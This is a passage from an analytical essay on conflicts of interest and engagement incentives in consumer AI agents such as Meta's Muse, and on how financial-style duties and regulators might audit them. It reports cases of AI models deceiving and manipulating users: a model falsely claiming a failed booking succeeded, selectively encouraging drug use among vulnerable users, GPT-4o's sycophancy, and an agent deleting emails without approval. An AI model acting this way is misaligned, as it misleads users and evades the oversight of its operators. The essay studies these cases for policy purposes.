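Li describes two experiments by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, that provide some evidence that conversation can sell sponsored products. When an AI system actively promoted sponsored eBooks in conversation, people chose them much more often than when they used a traditional search page. But when participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, the groups did not differ significantly, so the steered customers may have been nearly as happy with their books as the others.

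### Muse's shopping instructions

Instructions reportedly found in Meta's shopping agent, Muse, offer indirect evidence of how a company may instruct such an agent. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it found the file of instructions on 25 September. It gave the text to a news site, State of Brand, which published an article about it. The journalist Rijo (2026) summarised that article in October in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*. Profound has a commercial interest in the subject and warns that Meta may have changed the file since.

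The first instruction is to save the shopper money. By default, Muse searches at most three stores on the open web and returns at most ten products. It discards products priced far outside the normal range. According to the file, it is "imperative" that the top five results come from well-known merchants or websites. Muse also searches Meta's catalogue, and users can check out inside the chat only for products from that catalogue.

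Many of these instructions could serve the user. A very cheap listing may be a fake, and a well-known shop is more likely to give a refund. But if kettles normally cost $30 to $80, Muse might never show a good one on sale for $18 to a shopper who asked it to save money. Under Reg BI, limits like these would count as a restricted menu, which a broker must disclose if it is material, and the SEC's staff want firms to examine their "preferred lists" for conflicts. None of the reported instructions is to favour merchants who pay.

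In-chat checkout is the feature most likely to steer people towards Meta's catalogue, because it saves them effort. Profound tested for steering with 50 requests in one retail category, all from a single account. The catalogue typically returned about 60 products, while the web search found four. Muse then showed six products, usually four from the web and two from the catalogue. In this small sample, Muse did not display products in a way that favoured Meta's catalogue, but the test did not measure what people bought.

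A user should also know which shops Muse cannot search. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues* that Amazon has blocked it. Amazon complained that the agent captured shoppers' login details and did not identify itself. Muse may therefore present the best price it found without having searched one of the largest shops on the internet.

### How the companies earn money

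Meta plans to charge merchants a fee but has not published its size, according to Rijo. The analyst and investor Abdullah Al Rezwan argues that Muse may never need to carry advertising, because what it does on merchants' websites can inform the ads Meta sells on Facebook and Instagram. He is not describing Meta's practice. Meta does use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence*. A user could therefore receive an honest recommendation from Muse and still give Meta information about what she wants to buy, which it could use for ads. The reported instruction to save shoppers money would help protect them from being steered by the merchant fee if Muse follows it, but it doesn't restrict what Meta does with the data.

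Amazon sells its own products, charges other sellers on its site and sells advertising. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, lets an agent buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon combined this with other tools in Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep people in its app, collect data even on purchases from competitors and steer recommendations towards its advertisers. They offer no evidence that Amazon acts on this incentive, but they object that it does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

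In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who used Rufus, an earlier shopping assistant, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. People who already want to buy something are more likely to consult a shopping assistant, so Rufus may not have caused all of this difference. But a company that judges its assistant by completed purchases has little reason to want it to advise customers against buying.

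OpenAI earns money from subscriptions and from advertising in ChatGPT. According to Ji and colleagues, it reported in August 2026 that advertising was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. When it introduced ads in February, users could avoid them by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Dots come with paid plans, so OpenAI has less need to earn money from sellers through Dots.

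When OpenAI introduced a checkout feature in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee would not influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI considered whether each one offered the checkout as one factor in ranking them. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, and it may well have been, but the merchants who ranked higher for that reason were also the ones who paid OpenAI.

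OpenAI's promise about ads covers answers, and Li's experiment suggests it should also cover questions. Outsiders could test both by comparing conversations with and without ads. It would be harder to test whether ads have influenced which features OpenAI builds, because there is no ad-free version of the company to compare it with.

### Would a ban on advertising help?

Removing advertising would remove this conflict, but somebody would have to pay for the service. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a single AI platform that sets the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. In the model, advertising lets the platform offer a useful free plan to people who would otherwise get nothing. Subscribers to ad-free plans are worse off because ads make the middle plans less useful, which leaves these subscribers with a poorer alternative and lets the platform charge them more. Under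 some conditions, consumers as a group do best with a moderate limit on advertising rather than no limit or a complete ban.

The conclusion depends on there being only one platform, and competition might keep the price of the ad-free plan down. The model also assumes that ads make the service less useful and that people know this when they choose a plan. Those assumptions are reasonable for a banner beside an answer. But if an agent buys the more expensive of two flights without telling the user about the cheaper one, she doesn't know what the advertising cost her and can't take it into account when deciding whether to pay for an ad-free plan.

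## Engagement incentives

An engagement incentive, like the one behind the morning reports on the woman's savings, is harder to find than a commission. A commission can be traced through a contract, a payment and a product that the adviser recommends more often than its merits justify, whereas an engagement incentive favours no product and no payment depends on a single act. It can arise without anyone at the company deciding to take up more of her time. It can enter through training if the company rewards the model for replies that users like or come back for. The agent might also remember that she worries about money and mention it because she opens those messages, or learn to send the report when she is most likely to tap on it.

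### From a metric to a habit

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process in unusual detail, explaining how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters provide entertainment and companionship rather than carrying out tasks, and the project's stated goal was to raise engagement.

Meta began with two metrics. Breadth measures how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth measures how much those who chatted at all used them. A company cannot train a model on these figures directly, because they take days of use to collect. Meta therefore built reward models, which score a reply immediately. It built the main one from comparisons in which trained annotators chose the more engaging reply. It built others from users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone would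 continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Meta then used the scores to change the characters. It generated several replies to real users' messages and trained the model on the high-scoring ones. It also used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high score. Finally, it ran A/B tests, giving randomly chosen users the new version for a week and comparing their use with that of people who still had the old one.

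Seven of the eight versions released between the July 2024 launch and April 2025 raised engagement. The largest gains from one version to the next were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In the other version, depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model had favored the new version's replies to users 70.7% of the time. Meta concluded that it had trained too hard on an imperfect score and now keeps that rate below 65%. The limit guards against a score that no longer predicts engagement, but doesn't address whether engagement still helps users.

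The characters also learned to send pictures unprompted when one might enliven the conversation. But their rate of following instructions rose too, from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have chatted more partly because the product had improved. The two metrics cannot separate these explanations.

A personal agent also uses people's reactions to update its estimate of their preferences. If the woman opens her morning report, the agent may infer that she likes to follow her savings closely and send an evening report as well. After a month, she checks her balance twice a day out of habit. Her behaviour seems to confirm the inference, and the agent's predictions become more accurate. But her behaviour is weaker evidence of her preferences than it appears, because the agent's reports helped form the habit.

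### When an agent changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a system trained to satisfy people may change them. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied.

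A two-month example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A man who often orders takeaway wants to cook more. The agent's score is the sum of his ratings, each given according to his tastes at the time:

score = r₁(a₁) + r₂(a₂)

a₁ and a₂ are what the agent encourages in the first and second months, and r₁ and r₂ are the user's tastes in those months. At first he rates a month of cooking 6 and a month of takeaway 4. If the agent spends the first month encouraging takeaway and telling him not to feel guilty, he comes to rate takeaway 9 and cooking 3.

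| The agent encourages | Month 1 | Month 2 | Agent's score | Total by his original tastes | Total by his changed tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Takeaway | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 18 |

Switching halfway scores 10 at most, so the agent does best by encouraging takeaway throughout. It loses two points in the first month but gains three in the second, because his new tastes are easier to satisfy. The numbers alone do not show whether to count his original tastes, which favour cooking, or his changed tastes, which favour takeaway.

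An agent that looked only one month ahead would encourage cooking, since 6 is more than 4. A short horizon does not always help, though. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has a stronger incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Judging everything by the user's original preferences would protect the man in this example, but it would also hold people to views they had good reason to abandon. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. One objective permits only plans that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the agent doing nothing, and in several of the paper's examples, only doing nothing qualifies. Avoiding all influence would also be a mistake,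 because people use tutors and therapists partly to change.

This weakens the usual remedy in a suitability test, which is to ask the customer. In the second month, the man would sincerely say that he likes takeaway, and an up-to-date profile would support the agent's choice. A reviewer would need to know what he wanted before the agent started and what it had done since.

### Training on approval ratings

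Training on approval alone has produced manipulation in experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the new version.

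In the setting closest to a personal agent's work, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy-style chat, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to provide it.

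Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who tested the agent on 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of meeting no vulnerable ones. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

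Adding safety examples during training improved the models' test results but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The users were simulated and the model is now old. The vulnerable users were fairly easy to spot, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can do but doesn't measure how often commercial agents behave this way. However, an agent with years of someone's messages would have far more clues about whether that person is easily persuaded.

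### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, showed how approval ratings could affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made the effect worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback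 and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In an A/B test, users preferred the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version felt off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. By both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and based its decision on users' response.

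Many users complained within days, so the A/B test had not captured how people would judge the model once they noticed the flattery. Public embarrassment led OpenAI to correct the most obvious flattery quickly, but milder forms survived. The company went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the memo linked to his message included a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI still had an incentive to increase engagement after it corrected the model's behaviour.

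### Validation and longer conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and someone who falls in love with a chatbot might have kept talking anyway. But a system rewarded for longer conversations could learn from the same correlations.

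*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, describes how rewarding affirmation can harm people. When raters reward it, a model learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing, but a frightened user may need comfort while being wrong about what is happening.

Warning users about the incentive may not help much. In the focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), some participants could describe how chatbots flatter people but still felt drawn to the flattery. The paper adds that a chatbot can reinforce a user's view just by keeping an affirming tone and omitting contrary evidence.

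### Disloyalty without harm

Lange distinguishes three kinds of feedback that a developer might use. For the savings agent, they could look like this:

| What the company measures | Example | Lange's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to the user | Whether she had the cash she needed in March | No conflict of interest |
| Satisfaction | Her thumbs up for a morning report | A matter of competence, unless the company knows the measure misleads and keeps it to protect engagement |
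| Engagement linked to retention or revenue | How many days a month she opens the app | A conflict of interest |

By this standard, adding approval ratings to GPT-4o's training was at first a failure of care. It would have been disloyal if OpenAI had discovered the effect and kept the ratings because people used ChatGPT more.

Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary could not rely on her judgment. Likewise, a company that trains its agent to increase return visits would be in breach even if every user turned out better off. This would make enforcement easier, because a record of what the company rewarded is fairly definite, while harm from engagement may build up over months and have several causes.

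The standard is much stricter than Reg BI, which lets brokers keep many conflicts if they disclose them and limit their effects. Nearly every company wants its customers to return, and Lange accepts that developers may run profitable businesses and consider commercial factors. The claim is therefore most persuasive when an engagement target directly shapes how the agent treats people, and less so when a company only counts its users to see how the business is doing.

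Lange would have a company eliminate the conflict if it can, otherwise neutralise it, and stop the activity if it can do neither. The company could neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the agent's behaviour, letting outsiders review the agent's training, and recording the reasons for decisions that affect users. Lange thinks this is harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is at least distinct from the advice. An assistant's engagement metric may be hard to separate from what the model is trained to do. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that separate teams are not enough, since the team that judged the model's tone had noticed something wrong but could not stop the release.

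Erickson proposes a milder rule that would let a company keep engagement as a goal as long as it put the user's interests first. That would be easier for companies to accept, but a reviewer would have to find cases where the two goals conflicted and check which one prevailed.

### When people return for good reasons

Engagement often reflects real value. People go back to a good doctor, and someone learning Spanish benefits from practising every day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A company that ignored return visits might not notice that its agent had become worse. Expert ratings are also imperfect, since experts may prefer replies that users find cold or condescending.

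This is a good reason to measure engagement, but a weaker reason to reward it. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean a company cannot assume that it helps its most frequent users most.

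The case for engagement is also weaker for an agent that does errands than for a companion or a tutor. An agent that renews a passport without fuss gives its user little reason to open the app. Suppose two versions of an agent each complete 15 useful tasks a month, but users open the first 20 times and the second 30 times. The second would have a better return rate, even though it wastes users' time unless they value the ten extra visits for their own sake.

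### Robinhood's confetti

Massachusetts has tried to apply an adviser's duty to an app designed for engagement. In December 2020, the state's securities regulator accused the brokerage Robinhood of using gamification (features borrowed from games) to keep customers trading. Robinhood charged no commissions, but other firms paid it for the right to execute its customers' orders, so it earned more when customers traded more, whichever stocks they chose.

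The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint* (2020) alleged that confetti appeared on the screen after every trade. Customers on the waiting list for a new feature could move up by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day. Notifications directed people who had not yet traded to a list of the most popular stocks, without any check on whether those stocks suited them. The complaint compared this to a broker who hands a customer a list of stocks, acts surprised when she buys from it, and denies having recommended anything. One customer with no investment experience made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months.

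The state relied on a rule it had adopted that year, which imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers who give advice. Robinhood replied that it recommended nothing and that its customers made their own decisions. It sued to overturn the rule, and a lower court sided with the company. In August 2023, the state's highest court reversed that decision in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (Wendlandt, 2023), holding that the regulator had the authority to make the rule and that Reg BI did not displace it. The court left open whether the lists and notifications were recommendations.

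Robinhood settled in January 2024, before anyone had answered that question. It agreed to pay $7.5 million, which also covered service outages, its approval of risky options trading and a data breach. According to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Robinhood Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Fine* (2024), it may no longer show customers in the state celebrations tied to how often they trade, notifications promoting particular lists, or features that mimic games of chance. It also had to hire an independent consultant to evaluate its remaining engagement features.

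The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) describes the confetti more modestly, as appearing after a customer's first trade, and notes that Robinhood dropped it in March 2021. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings about its features. It told InvestmentNews that it rejected the idea that any part of its app had ever been "gamified".

The settlement is therefore weak evidence that game-like design breaches a fiduciary duty. But the order faults Robinhood for failing to supervise these features properly, which suggests another approach. A regulator could require a company to supervise its agent's notifications and rewards without first proving that each one was a recommendation.

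### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

The SEC proposed a general rule in July 2023. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes its aim as stopping brokers and advisers from using predictive technology to steer investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors. Firms would have had to evaluate their technology for conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm first. The rule would have covered dealings with investors even without a recommendation, which was the point Robinhood disputed.

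Critics objected most to the proposal's breadth. The definition included any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix" or similar method used for certain purposes, according to Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the proposal, warned that it could reach spreadsheets and ordinary software and objected that it put too little trust in disclosure. Industry groups argued that Reg BI and advisers' fiduciary duty already dealt with conflicts.

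It is unclear how much these objections contributed to the proposal's withdrawal. The SEC had new leadership by June 2025, when it withdrew this and 13 other proposals. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states only that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and would need a new proposal to pursue the subject again. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules* connects the withdrawal with testimony by the new chair, Paul Atkins, about returning rulemaking to "regular order".

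The objection that the rule is too broad has some merit, because a rule that covers every spreadsheet would make the serious cases hard to find among the paperwork. A narrower rule could apply only when a company uses engagement or approval data to train an agent, choose between versions of it, or decide when it contacts people. The objection about disclosure is less convincing here, because people in the focus groups recognised the flattery and were still drawn in.

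### What an auditor would need

Each part of a suitability test could detect some effect of an engagement incentive, but only the conflict of interest rules cover the incentive itself.

| Part of the test | What it could reveal | Company data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable basis | The company released the agent without testing it for flattery or dependence | Test results and objections from staff |
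| Customer-specific suitability | The agent led the user away from goals she had at the start | Dated versions of her profile, with the agent's suggestions before each change |
| Quantitative suitability | Messages increase but useful work does not | Message logs, and results for similar users whose agents write only when asked |
| Conflict of interest | Return visits or approval shape the agent's behaviour | Training rewards and their weights, rules for timing messages, staff targets and the reasons for each release |

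Outsiders could find flattery by talking to the agent, but they could not tell whether it came from an engagement target or an honest mistake. The company's records could show which. A company may already have most of this information because it needs the same figures to improve engagement, as Meta's account of its characters shows. An auditor should also ask for results by type of user, since an average could hide serious harm to 2% of users.

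An auditor may learn the most from the versions of an agent that a company rejected. A company could keep engagement out of its training rewards, build ten versions of an agent, and release the one that brings people back most often. Over several updates, this selection could push the agent in much the same direction as a reward for return visits. The auditor would therefore need the test results for all ten versions. If the company repeatedly passed over versions that served users equally well with fewer visits, its choices would reveal an incentive that the training data did not show.

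## Checking an agent against the duties

An auditor can study a company's rejected versions of an agent only if the company kept them and has to hand them over. Financial regulators can demand records whenever they examine brokers and investment advisers, but most companies that offer agents to consumers have no examiner.

### How finance enforces the duty

FINRA Rule 3110 requires every brokerage firm to have written supervisory procedures and a supervisor for each broker. Within a few months, a supervisor who read monthly turnover reports would probably notice the broker who turned over a customer's whole account seven times in a year. If the supervisor missed the trading, the firm would still have evidence of it, because SEC rules require the firm to keep order records for at least three years and the customer's account record for at least six years after the account closes.

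Examiners can ask for those records without waiting for a complaint. The SEC (2026) says its Division of Examinations covers more than 34,000 advisers, brokers and other entities. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA oversees about 3,184 brokerage firms and more than 639,000 representatives. Examiners can't look closely at all of them every year, so they choose which ones to examine based on risk. The SEC publishes its priorities in advance.

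The priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include several questions that a reviewer could ask about an AI agent. Do financial incentives undermine the adviser's impartiality? Do a product's time horizon, costs and ease of sale fit the client's profile? Did the broker weigh cost and reasonably available alternatives?

A customer can also try to recover her losses through FINRA's arbitration service, and her brokerage firm must take part if she demands it. Customers can't sue under Reg BI itself, so they usually claim negligence or breach of fiduciary duty under state law and cite the broken rule as evidence. The arbitrators' decision is almost always final.

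FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry. SEC examiners can refer what they find to the SEC's enforcement division (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*). On the day the SEC published those priorities, it also settled with an adviser that had failed to carry out its programme for preventing identity theft, imposing a $175,000 penalty. The charge concerned the firm's procedures, which shows that regulators can penalise a missing safeguard without first proving how much each customer lost.

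The threat of penalties has weakened somewhat. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026 and the money obtained to about $1.1 billion. The SEC's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by these numbers. Supervision, records and examinations continue even when the SEC brings fewer cases, but a firm has less reason to take them seriously if it expects no penalty.

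### What regulators expect of firms that use agents

FINRA treats an AI agent as a tool that the firm must supervise. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. A reviewer would need much the same records to repeat an agent's decision.

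The report also describes risks specific to agents. An agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. A badly designed reward function may lead it to make decisions that hurt investors. An agent trained to bring customers back would be an example, though FINRA doesn't mention engagement.

*FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that in January 2026 FINRA described early uses of agents and asked its members how they were handling the technology. FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions for agents include narrow system access, detailed activity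 logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts.

If a brokerage followed all these suggestions, its agent could research a fund but not buy it. Consumer agents such as Dots and Muse are moving in the other direction and can already help users buy things. FINRA's suggestions are not rules, so a firm might give an agent more access if it could show that it supervises the agent well.

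The SEC has mostly relied on existing duties. In its previous fiscal year, examiners looked at automated advice and AI tools to see whether firms' controls matched their disclosures and produced suitable recommendations, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Releases 2026 Exam Priorities*. The new priorities still cover AI, which the SEC now calls "super intelligence" under an executive order. Hunter cites the law firm MoFo's view that the emphasis has shifted from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend against attackers who use it, for example to fake voice messages. Examiners also plan to use AI themselves, which could help them spot patterns across many accounts.

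Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

### The missing examiner

If a bank or broker offers an agent, its regulators can examine how it does so. A company that offers an agent for mail, shopping and travel usually has no such regulator. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices but does not routinely inspect agents.

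The FTC's AI cases in 2024 were mostly about false advertising, such as one company's exaggeration of what its "AI lawyer" could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that these cases did not address the conflicts between companies and their users. They think the FTC's more recent actions against manipulative website design could be a basis for cases about agents, but it is unclear whether the FTC will bring any.

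Lawsuits by users would also miss many breaches. An agent that steers a user to a more expensive hotel may cost her $40, and she is unlikely to find out. If 100,000 users each lose $40, the total is $4 million, but nobody has much reason to sue.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. In February 2026, for example, a security researcher at Meta told an open-source agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. Reporting would help with visible failures like this one, but less with biased recommendations, which both the user and the company may fail to recognise as incidents.

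They also propose digital credentials for agents. An agent often logs in with its user's password, so the user's bank can't tell the two apart. A credential would let the bank check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised it to do. The bank could then refuse a transfer that exceeded the agent's permission, and investigators would know which company to ask about it.

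### Four proposals

Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote their proposal for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in August 2026. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* describes a voluntary standard for financial products that use AI, published by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, previously a draft by Senator Warner, became bill S. 5051 on 21 July and went to the Senate commerce committee. Warner is its only listed sponsor. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its research on agents and consumers in March. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) describes the CMA's approach as applying existing consumer law.

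| Proposal | Who is bound | What it requires | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | Developers and deployers, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare | Disclosure of commercial ties, no harmful steering, limits on data use, consent before high-stakes actions | Federal regulators, if Congress passes a law |
| Consumer Finance AI Standard | Companies that choose to follow it | Nine principles, including loyalty and active help | Consumer Reports, through tests |
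| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents that act for users on very large platforms | Loyalty, prudent care, obedience to instructions, privacy and records | The FTC, if Congress passes the bill |
| CMA's approach | Businesses that deal with UK consumers | Compliance with existing consumer law | The CMA |

The Stanford proposal would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only to the task she delegated. It would limit how her data is used even when the use does her no obvious harm. For example, a shopping agent's deployer could not study her purchases to learn about its competitors without her informed consent, just as a lawyer may not trade shares on information from a client.

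Warner's bill combines duties with a right of access. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to admit agents that users choose. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC and follow rules that users could not waive. An agent would have to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and respect the user's reasonable expectations, whatever the terms of service said. Its provider could not use the user's data for advertising or behavioural profiling. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes much the same duties in the bill as introduced.

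Some of the draft's wording is less strict than it looks. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but software has no money of its own, so the ban would be clearer if it named the provider. The draft also allows independent bodies to certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. A certifier cannot get most of its revenue from a single provider, but one that earned a fifth of its income from each of five providers would qualify and might still hesitate to fail any of them.

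The FTC could remove providers from its register and seek fines, with each affected user counting as a separate violation, which would help where many people suffer small losses. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but does not let them sue. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also questions how independently the FTC would act, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire its commissioners.

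Unlike the other proposals, the one from Consumer Reports includes a "duty of vigor", which requires a product to actively pursue the customer's interests, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant what her rights are. A passive agent that missed a refund deadline could satisfy a duty of loyalty but would violate the duty of vigor. Consumer Reports contrasts its standard with banks' existing checks on their models, which test whether a model is accurate, documented and safe for the bank. A model could pass those checks while extracting as much money as possible from customers.

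People seem wary of agents that handle their money. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 4,000 US adults, about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and 15% were comfortable with an agent applying for credit. The situations were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that users would welcome a limit on what an agent may do without asking.

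A great advantage of the CMA's approach is that the law is already in force. A UK business must not mislead consumers, whether a person or a bot makes the purchase, and the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. But whether a practice breaks that law often depends on how it would affect the decision of an "average consumer". Malloch and Rust wonder whether that test will still work when a shop's software deals with a customer's software and no person reads the offer.

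### Would something else work better?

Product liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to approve their agents first. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Dick Durbin, would make developers and deployers liable for harm to consumers and businesses. Liability is well suited to serious failures that victims notice, but it is less useful when an agent costs someone $75 a year, because she would have to discover the loss and prove that a defect caused it.

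Competition might help users who can see that their agent serves them badly. Goodman describes how independent agents could find better deals and help people avoid manipulative designs. If switching were easy, a company would have to serve its users well to keep them. But people can't judge much of what an agent does, so an agent may win customers by being pleasant rather than loyal. Warner's staff accept that competition is not enough. In their summary of the bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), they argue that an agent with access to email and credit cards must also behave in a "fiduciary-like" way.

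Users could also have a second agent check the first. It might notice that a recommended fund is expensive, or ask for a neutral comparison, as in the flight experiments. This needs no legislation, and the second agent could work for a company that gains nothing from the sale. But someone still has to make sure that company is loyal to the user. Two agents built on similar models may also make the same wrong inference about the user, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

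The main objection to new duties is their cost. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. Suppose a company earns 0.5% a year on the money its agent invests. It gets $10 from a user with $2,000 and $75 from a user with $15,000. A flat fee of $42.50 each would bring in the same total, but the poorer user would pay more than four times as much as before. She might stop using the agent, even though its advice had been good enough for her.

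This is a serious concern for people who can't afford a human adviser. The comparison of annuity sales across state borders is more encouraging, but it doesn't settle the question for agents, because annuities carry much larger commissions, which can cover the cost of compliance.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a man has $18,000 in a current account and has given an agent permission to manage his savings. The agent notices that he reads articles about fast-growing companies and infers that he wants growth. It compares three stock funds, chooses one and moves $15,000 into it. The fund charges 0.9% a year and passes 0.5%, or $75, to the agent's deployer. A nearly identical fund charges 0.4% and pays the deployer nothing. The man has a house deposit due in four months, but the agent did not open the email that mentions it.

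| Duty | Evidence needed | Result | When the check works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the product | A log showing that the agent read the fund's terms | Pass, if it did | Before the transfer |
| Know the customer | The source of each fact in his profile | Fail: nobody asked when he needs the money | Before |
| Fit the customer | His actual plans for the money | Fail because of the deposit | Mostly after |
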